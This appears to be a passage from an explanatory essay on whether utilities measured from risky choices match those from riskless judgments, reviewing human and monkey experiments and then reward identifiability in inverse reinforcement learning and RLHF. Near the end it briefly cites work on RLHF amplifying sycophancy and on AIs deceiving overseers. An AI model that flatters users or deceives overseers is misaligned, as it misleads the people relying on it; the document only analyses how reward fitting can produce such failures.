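The weight *w* cancels, so going from *t*₁ to *t*₂ adds the same utility as going from 5,000 francs to *t*₁. Further questions give more sums at equal steps of utility. The experimenter doesn't need to know *w* or even the probability, so an event such as "the surgery succeeds" would also work. Since neither option is sure, a special liking for certainty can't affect the answers.

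The method needs *w* to stay the same from one question to the next. In the rank-dependent theories, the weight depends on whether an outcome is the better or the worse one, so the experimenter has to keep the 1,000 and 2,000 francs below all the other sums. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the method also works when the value of money depends on the state, as it did for Mr. Smith. It gives equal steps of utility within one state, but it can't compare the size of a step when his wife lives with that of a step when she dies.

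In their first experiment, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live depending on the disease. Starting from 6 years, the 41 participants in the final analysis gave average answers of 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, at equal steps of utility. Twenty of them also gave probability equivalents for their own first three answers, using lotteries between 6 years and their fourth answer. A second experiment asked similar questions about returns on an investment, and 35 of its participants gave probability equivalents. If people maximised expected utility, every row below would contain the same number three times:

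| Outcome | Utility from tradeoffs | Utility from probability equivalents, years of life | Utility from probability equivalents, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step up | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| Two steps up | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| Three steps up | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

Utilities from certainty equivalents were closer to those from tradeoffs, differing significantly for years of life but not for money. Participants were more cautious about years of life than about money, yet their tradeoff curves for the two were about equally curved. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution came from stronger departures from expected utility, not from valuing years differently. However, every participant answered the tradeoff questions first, so the order may have contributed to the differences between methods.

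### One utility from four measurements

Abdellaoui and colleagues used the tradeoff method to compare risky utility with judged strengths of preference. They recruited 50 economics students in Cachan, France, and dropped three who gave erratic answers. Each of the remaining 47 worked at a computer with an experimenter present. The program found the sum that would make two options equally good by narrowing down a range with simple choices, instead of asking students to name the sum. When it repeated a choice as a check, students gave the same answer at least 92% of the time.

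The tradeoff questions used the lotteries described above and went on to a sixth sum, *t*₆. The strength-of-preference questions involved no risk. A student saw two changes, one from 5,000 francs to her own *t*₁ and the other from *t*₁ to some larger sum, and said which change was more important to her. The program adjusted the larger sum until she found the changes equally important, which gave *s*₂, the next step on her riskless scale. Further questions gave *s*₃ to *s*₆ in the same way. With the utility of 5,000 francs at 0 and that of the sixth sum at 1, the average sums in francs were as follows:

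| Utility | Tradeoffs between lotteries | Judged strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The sums in the top row are identical because the judgments started from *t*₁. In every later row the judged sum is higher, by about 12% in the last, but none of the differences is statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211). Both utility curves also flatten significantly as the sums grow, so the two methods don't agree merely because both produce straight lines.

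Students might still have answered both kinds of question with the same shortcut. In every tradeoff question, the step up has to make up for the same loss of 1,000 francs. A student could therefore try to keep the steps equally important, as she does when she judges changes directly. To rule this out, the researchers also asked for certainty equivalents, where a shortcut would probably be different. The first 13 students had finished before the researchers realised there was time for more questions, so only 34 took part in all four measurements.

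In one set of questions, the better outcome had a probability of 1/3. Each student gave three sure sums:

- *c*₂, exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of *t*₆, with 5,000 francs otherwise
- *c*₁, exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of *c*₂, with 5,000 francs otherwise
- *c*₃, exactly as good as a 1/3 chance of *t*₆, with *c*₂ otherwise

Under expected utility, *c*₂ has a utility of 1/3, *c*₁ has 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and *c*₃ has 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. In the other set, participants gave three sums, *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, in the same way but with a probability of 2/3. Under expected utility, their utilities are 4/9, 2/3 and 8/9.

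The researchers fitted a one-parameter curve to each student's answers under each method and tested whether the parameter differed between methods. The test's F statistic should be around 1 if the methods give the same curve on average. The parameter did not differ significantly between the tradeoffs, the judged strengths and the 1/3 questions (F(2, 66) = 0.54, p = 0.58). It did differ significantly across the four methods when the researchers added the 2/3 questions and assumed expected utility (F(3, 99) = 6.39, p = 0.001).

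The average answer for *d*₂ was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility this sum should have a utility of 2/3, but on the tradeoff scale it takes 18,023 francs to reach 2/3. Earlier studies had found that people on average treat a probability of 2/3 as if it were about 0.51 and leave 1/3 roughly unchanged. Weighting 2/3 as 0.51 gives *d*₂ a utility of 0.51, which is closer to the tradeoff scale, where 14,244 francs has a utility of 0.5. The same correction gives *d*₁ a utility of 0.26 and *d*₃ a utility of 0.76. After the correction, the four methods did not differ significantly (F(3, 99) = 0.63, p = 0.6).

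These averages also allow a rough check of how well the students' judgments about sure sums predict their answers about lotteries. If we draw straight lines between the judged sums, *t*₆ has a utility of about 0.91. A 2/3 chance of *t*₆ then has a utility of 0.60, the same as about 17,700 francs for sure. If we replace the probability with a weight of 0.51, the utility is 0.46, the same as about 14,300 francs for sure. The students' average answer was 13,329 francs, so the first prediction is about a third too high and the second only about 7% too high.

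### How far to trust the agreement

The main comparison found no difference, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. When each student's utility is described as a power of the sum, a power of 1 gives a straight line and lower powers give curves that flatten faster. The median power was 0.77 for tradeoffs, 0.64 for judged strengths, 0.88 for the 1/3 questions, and −0.33 for the 2/3 questions under expected utility. The researchers included the 2/3 questions partly to show that they could detect a difference, but detecting one this large does not show that they could detect a modest one. The powers for judged strengths had a standard deviation of 2.04 across the 47 students, which leaves their average uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction.

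Direct comparisons of the sums also leave some doubt. Even after the correction, all three answers to the 2/3 questions were lower than the tradeoff scale implied. None of these differences was significant, although the p-value for *d*₃ was 0.084. Linear interpolation between the tradeoff sums could account for part of the differences.

Equal averages also don't show that each student has the same utility for judged strength of preference and risky choice. The average curves could still agree if some students were intrinsically risk averse and others risk seeking to the same degree. The farmers differed substantially in their intrinsic risk attitudes, and the usual kind of probability weighting doesn't easily explain why most of them were risk seeking. People tend to treat probabilities above 1/3 as smaller than they are, which should make them look more cautious than their judged strengths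 imply, unless the chance of the better outcome is small.

The weight of 0.51 came from earlier experiments, so the researchers didn't choose it to make their curves agree. But they applied the same weight to every student, even though people weight probabilities differently. The comparison between tradeoffs and judged strengths avoids this problem because each student's weight cancels out.

Many questions used a student's earlier answers, so a mistake in one answer could affect later ones, and the comparisons at different points of the curve are not independent tests. Abdellaoui and colleagues suspect that students paid too much attention to 5,000 francs and *t*₁, which served as the standard for every judged change. This could explain why the judged sums were always higher.

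A more serious weakness is that the students never received any of the sums. Each got a flat 150 francs, about $25, while *t*₆ averaged about $4,500. Small prizes would not have helped, because utility is almost a straight line over small sums. The researchers cite surveys which found that real payments make answers to simple choices less variable and people more averse to risk, but have little other effect. But greater risk aversion would change the answers about lotteries, and nobody can pay a student for correctly judging which change is more important to her. Curves that agree for imaginary money might therefore differ for real money.

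The researchers tried two other methods but reported them only briefly because the answers were noisier. The first used certainty equivalents of lotteries with several probabilities, and its results agreed with the rest after the correction for weighting. In the second, the lottery-equivalent method, students compared two lotteries and adjusted the probability in one of them. Its results partly disagreed with the rest under expected utility, and the correction made the disagreement larger.

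Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people who have to answer with a probability focus too much on probabilities. This is plausible, since Wakker and Deneffe's participants also looked most cautious when they answered with probabilities. But it means that correcting for probability weighting reconciled the methods only when students adjusted sums of money.

### Days with migraine

Before Abdellaoui and colleagues ran their experiment, Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) had found, in *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, that correcting for probability weighting was not enough to reconcile risky and riskless utilities. Their questions, which Bujold, Seak and colleagues (2021) describe in *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys*, were about days with migraine. In the risky questions, participants chose between living 20 years with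 migraine on a fixed number of days a week and living 20 years with the number of days set by a lottery between two other numbers. In the riskless questions, they judged, for example, whether the difference between no days and one day was larger than that between one day and three days.

Stalmeier and Bezembinder tested with eight participants whether risky utilities corrected for weighting matched riskless utilities. The two clearly differed (F(1, 7) = 132). The researchers then considered whether the two kinds of question led people to think about the outcomes differently. For example, one day of migraine a week is a loss to someone who compares it with perfect health, but a gain to someone who compares it with three days a week. When the researchers made the gains and losses the same in both methods, the two utility curves were identical for the seven participants in that analysis.

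Bujold and colleagues say that correcting for probability weighting makes the utilities identical, but Stalmeier and Bezembinder had tested that correction alone and rejected it. Stalmeier and Bezembinder's evidence that both corrections together are enough is much weaker than their evidence against the first alone, because they had seven participants and could have missed even a fairly large difference. The shift they propose resembles the one Hershey and Schoemaker used to explain their participants' inconsistent answers about money. If both accounts are right, someone who wants to predict a patient's choices among risky treatments from her judgments about sure outcomes needs to know what she compares each outcome with, as well as how she weights the probabilities.

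## Experiments that take both utilities from actual choices

The students who judged improvements in francs never received the money, and Stalmeier and Bezembinder's participants did not have to live with migraine as a result of their answers. People may not act on such judgments. Ana could say that going from Lyon to Rome is the bigger improvement and still plan her summers as if it were the smaller one. Judgments are also scarce outside the laboratory, and developers who fit rewards to people's behaviour mostly have records of choices.

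Researchers have derived cardinal utility scales from noisy choices among sure options, from trade-offs between goods and from payments over time. Most found that the resulting utility differs from utility measured from risky choices. In each case, though, the difference could instead come from a false assumption used to build the scale.

### Monkeys choosing juice

Bujold and colleagues relied on noise in the choices of two male rhesus monkeys, A and B. After every trial, the monkeys received the blackcurrant juice they had chosen. A screen showed each sure amount as a horizontal line between two vertical ones, and a higher line meant more juice. A gamble appeared as two shorter horizontal lines, whose widths showed the probabilities. The monkeys had trained with these symbols for two years, and they chose by moving a joystick towards the option they wanted. Monkey A completed 22 daily sessions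 of about 423 trials each, and monkey B completed 7 sessions of about 338.

For the riskless utility, the monkeys chose between two sure amounts that differed by only 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 ml, so they sometimes took the smaller one. The researchers repeated this at different points between 0.05 and 0.5 ml and used the logistic formula to convert how often the monkeys chose the larger amount into utility differences. Suppose two amounts are 0.03 ml apart, and a monkey takes the larger one 70% of the time when both are near 0.1 ml but only 60% when both are near 0.4 ml. The utility differences, measured in units of the noise, are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the utility curve is about twice as steep near 0.1 ml as near 0.4 ml. Adding up such differences from the smallest amount to the largest gives the full curve.

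To measure utility under risk, the researchers had the monkeys choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. They first looked for the certainty equivalent of a gamble between 0.5 ml and nothing. Under expected utility theory, the utility of that amount is halfway up the utility scale. They then used the amount as an outcome in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities one quarter and three quarters of the way up, and repeated the step once more.

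The riskless curves were close to straight lines, while the risky curves were S-shaped, getting steeper over small amounts and flatter over large ones. Both monkeys gambled readily when the amounts were small and became cautious when they were large.

Probability weighting explained part of this. Bujold and colleagues fitted the risky choices with and without weights, and the model with weights did better. In that model, both monkeys treated an even chance of the larger amount as if it were better than even. Including the weights moved the risky curves closer to the riskless ones, although the change was not significant for monkey B. The shapes still differed clearly for both monkeys (F(1, 42) = 72.7 and F(1, 12) = 24.2).

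Weights alone can't explain why a monkey would switch between seeking and avoiding risk as the amounts grow. All the gambles had even chances, so a monkey needs only one weight. Suppose its utility is a straight line and it gives the larger amount a weight of 0.6. An even chance of 0 or 0.2 ml is then worth 0.12 ml, and an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 ml is worth 0.42 ml. Both values are above the gambles' averages of 0.1 and 0.4 ml, so the monkey seeks risk in both cases. It would do so at any amounts, and with a weight below 0.5 it would always avoid risk.

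Bujold and colleagues also checked how well each curve predicted the choices between sure amounts. The riskless curve's predictions correlated with the observed percentages at 0.44 for monkey A and 0.48 for monkey B. With the risky curve, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.09, and neither was significant. This comparison is biased towards the riskless curve, because the researchers had fitted that curve to sure choices. They also found no correlation from day to day between the shapes of the two curves, but we can infer little from that. If a monkey's utility never changed, its daily estimates would differ only by error, and we would not expect the errors in the two curves to correlate.

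### What the monkeys' mistakes might measure

The shape of the riskless curve depends on the assumption that the noise is the same for every amount. If the noise near 0.4 ml were half the noise near 0.1 ml, a utility step half as large would produce equally consistent choices, so a curve that flattens could look straight. Bujold and colleagues acknowledge that constant noise is a simplification and that noise in the brain may change when neurons fire near the limits of their range. The overall level of noise did not differ significantly between the risky and riskless choices, but this comparison can't show whether noise varies with the amount.

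Some of the mistakes may also have been perceptual. The height of the frame on the screen stood for 1.5 ml, so a difference of 0.02 ml moved the line by little more than 1% of that height. A monkey might take the smaller amount because it could not tell which line was higher. If the lines are equally hard to tell apart at every height, such mistakes will produce a straight utility curve however the monkey values the juice. In the risky trials, the sure amounts ranged from 0 to 0.5 ml, so most of the comparisons were easier to see. Bujold and colleagues compare the sure choices to a perceptual task and say these choices may have required much more attention.

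Habit could have affected choices involving gambles more than choices among sure options. Monkeys tend to repeat a choice that has just turned out well and switch after one that has not, and in other experiments their attitude to gambles reversed after wins or losses. A sure option always delivers what the screen shows, so habit has less opportunity to affect those choices. The researchers suggest that future studies estimate utility trial by trial instead of pooling all the trials in an experiment.

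Satiety is a less likely explanation. A monkey that has drunk a lot of juice may have less desire for more, but Bujold and colleagues alternated the order of the two tasks or ran them on different days, so satiety should have affected both curves about equally. They also ended a session when a monkey began to make many errors.

The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a scale fitted to the monkeys' sure choices in the usual way would mispredict their gambles, but weaker evidence that the monkeys valued juice differently under risk. Someone who has only the sure choices faces the same practical problem whether or not the monkeys' valuations changed. The experiment used only two monkeys, so we can't tell how common the pattern is.

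### Snacks and drinks

Experimenters can avoid relying on mistakes by letting people trade one good for another. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, did this with 60 people at New York University. Each participant picked a favourite drink and a favourite snack and received eight of each, so that they had something to lose. At the end, the experimenters carried out one randomly selected choice.

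In the riskless task, a participant might choose between gaining four cartons of milk with four chocolates and gaining one carton with seven chocolates. In other questions, she chose which of two such bundles she would rather lose. In the risky task, both options included one carton for sure, and she might choose between a 40% chance of four chocolates and a 10% chance of seven. The risky task also had corresponding questions about losses. The screens for the two tasks looked almost the same.

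Chung and colleagues described the value of *x* drinks and *y* snacks by

[β*x*^ρ + (1 − β)*y*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where β measures how much the person prefers drinks to snacks. For gains, ρ was about 0.74. With a power below 1, people prefer a mixture to a lot of one good. In the risky task, the researchers fitted powers of 0.62 for drinks and 0.63 for snacks, after allowing for probability weighting. These averages are fairly close. If *x* chocolates are worth *x*^0.74, an undistorted coin toss between eight chocolates and none is worth about 3.1 chocolates for sure. With a power of 0.63, it is worth about 2.7.

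For losses, the utilities from risky and riskless choices did not match. In the risky task, most people gambled to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts. In that theory, they do so because each further loss hurts less than the last. If so, people should also prefer to concentrate their sure losses on one good, for instance by giving up all their chocolates and keeping all their milk, but they usually preferred to give up some of each. About half of the participants both sought risk in losses and tried to keep a mixture.

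Riskless and risky curvature were also only weakly correlated across people, at 0.18 for gains and 0.12 for losses, and neither correlation was significant. Chung and colleagues could compare only 41 people for gains and 51 for losses, so the data don't rule out correlations of up to about 0.47 and 0.38. Even with correlations that high, a person's sure choices would predict her attitude to risk poorly. The risky estimates were at least consistent with each other, since curvature for drinks and curvature for snacks correlated at over 0.9.

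Neither satiety nor a distant future could easily explain these differences, because people made both kinds of choice within an hour and received the goods from only one of them. The assumption about how the two goods combine matters more, because sure trades alone give only an ordinal utility.

Suppose someone has eight chocolates and eight cartons of milk, and values *x* chocolates and *y* cartons at (√*x* + √*y*)⁶. She would rather lose four of each than all eight chocolates, because four of each is worth 4,096 to her and eight cartons of milk alone are worth 512. Suppose instead that she must either lose four chocolates for sure or toss a coin to decide whether she loses all eight or none, and that she keeps all her milk either way. The sure loss leaves her with a value of about 12,700 and the coin toss with an average of 16,640, so the same utility function also leads her to gamble.

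Under this formula, having more milk makes each chocolate much more valuable. Chung and colleagues chose snacks and drinks because they assume these goods don't interact so strongly. The assumption is plausible for chocolate and milk, but participants' choices among sure options can't confirm it on their own.

### Payments on two dates

Economists who study patience often need to know how quickly the utility of each extra euro falls as the amount grows. Suppose someone finds €100 now and €110 in a year equally good. If her utility for money is linear, she discounts the later payment at 10% a year. If her utility is the square root of the amount, the rate is about 5%, because √110 is about 5% more than √100.

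Bujold and colleagues cite Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2008) as an exception to the finding that utility over time differs from risky utility. But Andersen and colleagues measured utility with lotteries, assuming expected utility, and then used the result to calculate discount rates. Their method assumes that the two utilities are the same and doesn't test whether they are.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, measured both. For risk, they asked for the certainty equivalents of lotteries. For time, they offered a sum *y* now together with a sum *x* later, and looked for the single payment *G* now that was exactly as good. If utilities add up over time,

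*u*(*G*) = *u*(*y*) + *d* × *u*(*x*),

where *d* is the weight of the delay. Because they kept the delay the same in all the questions, they could estimate *d* along with the curve. Discounting by itself therefore can't bend the curve.

The experiment included 65 students in Rotterdam, who answered hypothetical questions about sums of up to €1,000. It also included 50 students in Paris, who each had a one in 20 chance of playing one of the questions about gains for real, with up to €200 at stake.

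The median student in Rotterdam found €300 in a year exactly as good as €271.50 now. When the offer also included €100 now, the median answer was €371.50, exactly €100 more, as linear utility predicts. If utility were the square root of the amount, the answer should have been about €701, because the first €100 would be worth much more than the step from €271.50 to €371.50.

Answers about risk followed a different pattern. In Paris, the median value of a one in four chance of €50 was €17, and that of a one in four chance of €200 was €39. If utility were linear, the larger prize would have been worth four times as much, or €68, whatever weight the students gave to the probability. For delayed payments, €50 in six months was worth €38 and €200 in six months was worth €163, a little over four times as much. On the fitted curve for risk, the utility of €64 is halfway between the utilities of nothing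 and €200, while on the curve for time the midpoint is about €101.

For gains, the curves differed significantly in both cities. For losses, they differed in Rotterdam but not in Paris. Students' utility under risk was also barely correlated with their utility over time, at 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris for gains. The estimates were noisy, which could have lowered these correlations, but noise alone probably doesn't explain why they are so close to zero. When Abdellaoui and colleagues re-estimated the Paris students' utility over time with additional questions, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.56.

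If a student doubts that she will receive a payment due in six months, her choices about time also involve risk. The researchers tested a model that allowed for this doubt, but it did not fit the answers any better. However, the Paris students discounted gains at 54% a year, compared with 12% in Rotterdam, where all payments were hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the prospect of real payments may have made the future seem riskier, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

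Students may also have treated the questions as arithmetic. Someone who just adds the two payments will appear to have linear utility. The researchers removed students whose answers were close to the plain sum, and the conclusions didn't change. This check would miss a student who takes 10% off the later payment before adding, and the median answers in Rotterdam roughly match that rule.

Even careful answers might reveal little about how much the students would enjoy the money. A student can save a payment and spend it later, so she may care only about the total. Her utility for dated payments would then be linear, even if each further euro she spends in a month adds less enjoyment than the last. Abdellaoui and colleagues reply that people seldom reschedule money in this way, and that discount rates for money and for consumption are correlated. The lotteries avoid part of the problem, because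 a student who wins nothing has nothing to spread over time.

### Dividing a budget between two dates

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger estimated utility from how people divided money between a sooner and a later payment. Someone with linear utility should put everything on the date that gives the better return after discounting, but if each extra dollar adds less utility, she should usually split the money. Andreoni and Sprenger found reasonable levels of both discounting and curvature, and observed that researchers who infer curvature from risk aversion instead get exceptionally curved utility.

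The same kind of choice can test whether risk changes the utility. Suppose each of the two payments arrives with probability one half. Under expected utility, every division of the money is worth half as much as before, so the best division stays the best. Replacing one half with another weight would not change this. Yet Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found robust violations of expected utility. They could describe their data well by allowing for a disproportionate preference for certainty, much like the models that give sure outcomes a utility of their own.

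Cheung (2015), in a comment also titled *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found another explanation for at least part of the result. In the original design, two independent lotteries decided whether the sooner and later payments arrived. If each payment has a 50% chance of arriving, someone who puts all her money on one date has a 50% chance of getting nothing, but dividing it between the dates lowers that chance to 25%. She may therefore divide her money to spread the risk, even if her utility for each payment is the same as it was without risk.

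When Cheung used a single lottery for both payments, so that either both arrived or neither did, the effect shrank by half. When he replaced the budgets with a price list, in which people choose repeatedly between fixed options, the effect disappeared. A separate utility for certainty might explain the remaining half, but then the effect should also have appeared with the price list.

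## What a reward function learned from sure outcomes leaves undetermined

Developers who train AI systems on rewards fitted to people's choices usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each transition, in which action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. A trajectory is one complete course of events, and its return is

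*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …,

where *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on are the rewards of its transitions in order, and the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

If transitions are random, every policy is a lottery over trajectories. Choosing a policy by its expected return therefore treats the return as a risky utility. But the people who provide the data often compare finished trajectories, which are sure options.

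Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates this method to revealed preference in economics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people instead compare pairs of trajectories, or pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by purpose, since learning from feedback does not try to explain observed behaviour.

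Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions fit an unlimited amount of each kind of data. Usually more than one fits, but if they all have the same optimal policies, a developer who only wants an optimal policy can use any of them.

### Comparisons without mistakes

An example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows when it does matter. A safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.5, so it is optimal. If the win were 9, the expected reward would be −0.5 and the safe action would be optimal. Someone who compares the three possible results without error prefers the win to the safe result and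 the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. A learner therefore can't work out from her answers which action to choose, just as it couldn't tell Ana and Ben apart from their sure choices.

In some environments, though, error-free comparisons reveal more than a ranking of single rewards. Skalse and colleagues let people compare trajectory fragments, which are stretches of behaviour of any length. In one of their environments, a person can repeat two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ, as often as she likes. She finds taking the better action once exactly as good as taking the other twice in a row, because both have a return of 1 + γ. This fixes the ratio of the two rewards, just as Ana's plans for two summers placed Lyon on a scale. Her comparisons determine the rewards up to multiplication by a positive constant.

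In another of their environments, a single transition has a positive reward and nothing of value happens afterwards, so rewards of 1 and 1,000 fit the comparisons equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove that every environment lies between these extremes. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant never changes the comparisons, and any change that preserves all the comparisons is an increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero. The exception is the rewards of impossible transitions, which no comparison can determine.

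If people compare only complete trajectories from a starting state, their choices cannot reveal some further changes to the rewards. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward of each transition, where Φ assigns a number to every state. The first transition adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) to the return, and the second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), so the terms in Φ(*s*₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀) over a whole trajectory. If Φ is the same in every starting state, all returns change by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. Rewards for unreachable transitions can also take any value. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons never reveal these changes or the unit of the rewards, but they do not give a complete list of what else the comparisons leave undetermined.

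A ranking of complete trajectories is enough to find an optimal policy when the environment is deterministic, because each policy then leads to one trajectory from a given start. When outcomes depend on chance, policies have to be compared by their average reward over possible trajectories, which a ranking alone doesn't determine. Skalse and colleagues therefore consider error-free comparisons insufficient in stochastic environments.

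Comparing short pieces of behaviour can fail to show which longer behaviour is better, even when outcomes are certain. In a second example by Knox and colleagues, a system can finish a task in one step with a large penalty or in two steps with smaller penalties. If the single step has a reward of −3, the two-step route is better when its steps have rewards of −1 each and worse when they have rewards of −2 each. Someone who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases.

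### What Boltzmann noise adds

Comparisons become more informative if people make the right kind of mistakes. On the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing one fragment over another depends on the difference between their returns, through the logistic formula with noise parameter *k*. One can also compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If a person chooses the transition with probability *P*, its reward must be

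*R* = (1/*k*) × ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

If *k* is 1, for example, a transition that she chooses 73% of the time has a reward of about 1. Skalse and colleagues prove in this way that unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition if *k* is known.

If people compare only complete trajectories, their choices don't determine potential shaping or the rewards of unreachable transitions, but neither affects the optimal policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) therefore concludes that Boltzmann comparisons determine the optimal policy if the person can see everything that happens.

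This good result also depends on which fragments people compare. Knox and colleagues point out that if the two fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward does not change the comparisons, with or without noise. Yet it can reverse the best behavior in a task that ends on success. A system that receives −1 for each step will hurry to the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, the system receives +1 for each step and will avoid the goal for as long as it can. The comparison with an empty fragment rules out such a shift, but developers rarely ask people for that comparison.

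Skalse and colleagues also consider people who compare lotteries over trajectories, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and have the return as their utility. These comparisons determine the rewards up to a positive scale factor, potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions. Boltzmann comparisons of complete trajectories leave the same things undetermined, except that knowing *k* also fixes the scale. So it seems a developer could replace questions about lotteries with noisy comparisons of sure outcomes and lose nothing.

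### One return for noise and for risk

The two kinds of data are interchangeable only because the model assumes that the return whose average a person maximises under risk also determines how often she makes mistakes.

Suppose someone chooses B over A 73% of the time and C over B 88% of the time. With *k* at 1, the logarithms of the odds are about 1 and 2, so the fitted utilities of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of A or C is then worth 1.5, and a system that maximises expected return will choose it over B. But the person's risky utility may be 1 − e^(−*v*), where *v* is the fitted utility, as it would be for someone with the exponential *g* described earlier and an α of 1:

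| Option | Fitted utility *v* | Risky utility 1 − e^(−*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.632 |
| C | 3 | 0.950 |
| Even chance of A or C | 1.5 | 0.475 |

She prefers B to the lottery, so the system would gamble on her behalf against her wishes. More data about sure options would not correct this error, because the fitted utilities already predict those choices correctly. For example, they predict that she chooses C over A about 95% of the time, and she does. We could reveal the error with one question about a lottery, by asking her what chance of C, with A otherwise, is exactly as good as B. The fitted utilities predict one third, but her answer is about two thirds, since 0.632/0.950 is 0.67.

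One could instead call 1 − e^(−*v*) her true return and say that her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann model. Either way, someone has to ask her about risk before the system can choose lotteries for her.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose as the model assumes, so the example does not contradict their theorem. But Skalse and Abate note that most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, and the example violates this assumption. Bujold and colleagues tested the assumption directly in monkeys, and it failed.

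### A wrong model of the noise

The scale can also be wrong if the noise does not have the assumed form. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their utilities. In the example, the odds of choosing B over A are 0.73/0.27 = 2.7, and the odds of choosing C over B are 0.88/0.12 = 7.3. If A has a utility of 1, B therefore has 2.7 and C has about 19.8.

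The utilities 1, 2.7 and 20.1 fit the sure choices exactly as well as 0, 1 and 3, because each is the exponential of the original utility. But they place B 9% of the way from A to C instead of a third. Consider a lottery that gives C with a probability of 20% and A otherwise. On the first scale it is worth 0.6, less than B's 1. On the new scale it is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20.1 = 4.8, more than B's 2.7. Changing the noise model has the same effect on predicted choices under risk as changing the person's attitude to risk, and we can't tell from sure choices which change is right.

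Other errors are less harmful. If we replace the logistic noise with the normal distribution that Thurstone used, B lies 34% of the way from A to C, close to its previous position. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports simulations that generated choices with several kinds and levels of noise but always fitted the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed noise level. The results were fairly robust to these mismatches. This suggests that small errors in the shape of the noise do little harm, but the simulations could not show which kind of noise people have.

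Some errors can be detected in the data. Suppose the person is distracted and answers a fifth of the questions at random. To produce the same observed choice rates for A against B and B against C, she must choose B over A about 79% of the time and C over B 97.5% of the time when she pays attention. This places B 26% of the way from A to C, so a 30% chance of C, with A otherwise, is better than B on this scale but worse on the original one. Overall, however, she will choose C over A only 89% of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 95%. Under that model, the log-odds of choosing B over A and C over B add up to the log-odds of choosing C over A, which one can check in the data.

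Developers can fit the model even when the check fails. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the fit converges, but to a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared and how often. In one example, the fitted reward ranks B above A, although people would judge A better on careful reflection.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar failure with four responses to a prompt, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. People prefer *c* to *b* 64% of the time, *b* to *d* 98% of the time and *d* to *c* 94% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no utilities can represent. On average, the log-odds favour *a* and *b* over *c* and *d*, but the fitted reward is lower for *a* and *b*. These artificial cases were chosen to show that such reversals are possible, not that they are common.

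### Rewards in a changed environment

A demonstrator, unlike someone comparing finished trajectories, has to choose before she knows what will happen. Suppose a delivery driver demonstrating a route can take a shortcut that is equally likely to get her there early or leave her stuck in traffic. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise can infer the shortcut's average reward from how often she takes it. If that average is 1, arriving early could be worth 3 and getting stuck −1, or the reverse.

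The difference matters if the learner uses the reward in a city where the shortcut works 90% of the time. The first pair of values gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, and the second gives 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. Pairs of values that average 1 in the old city can have any expected reward in the new one.

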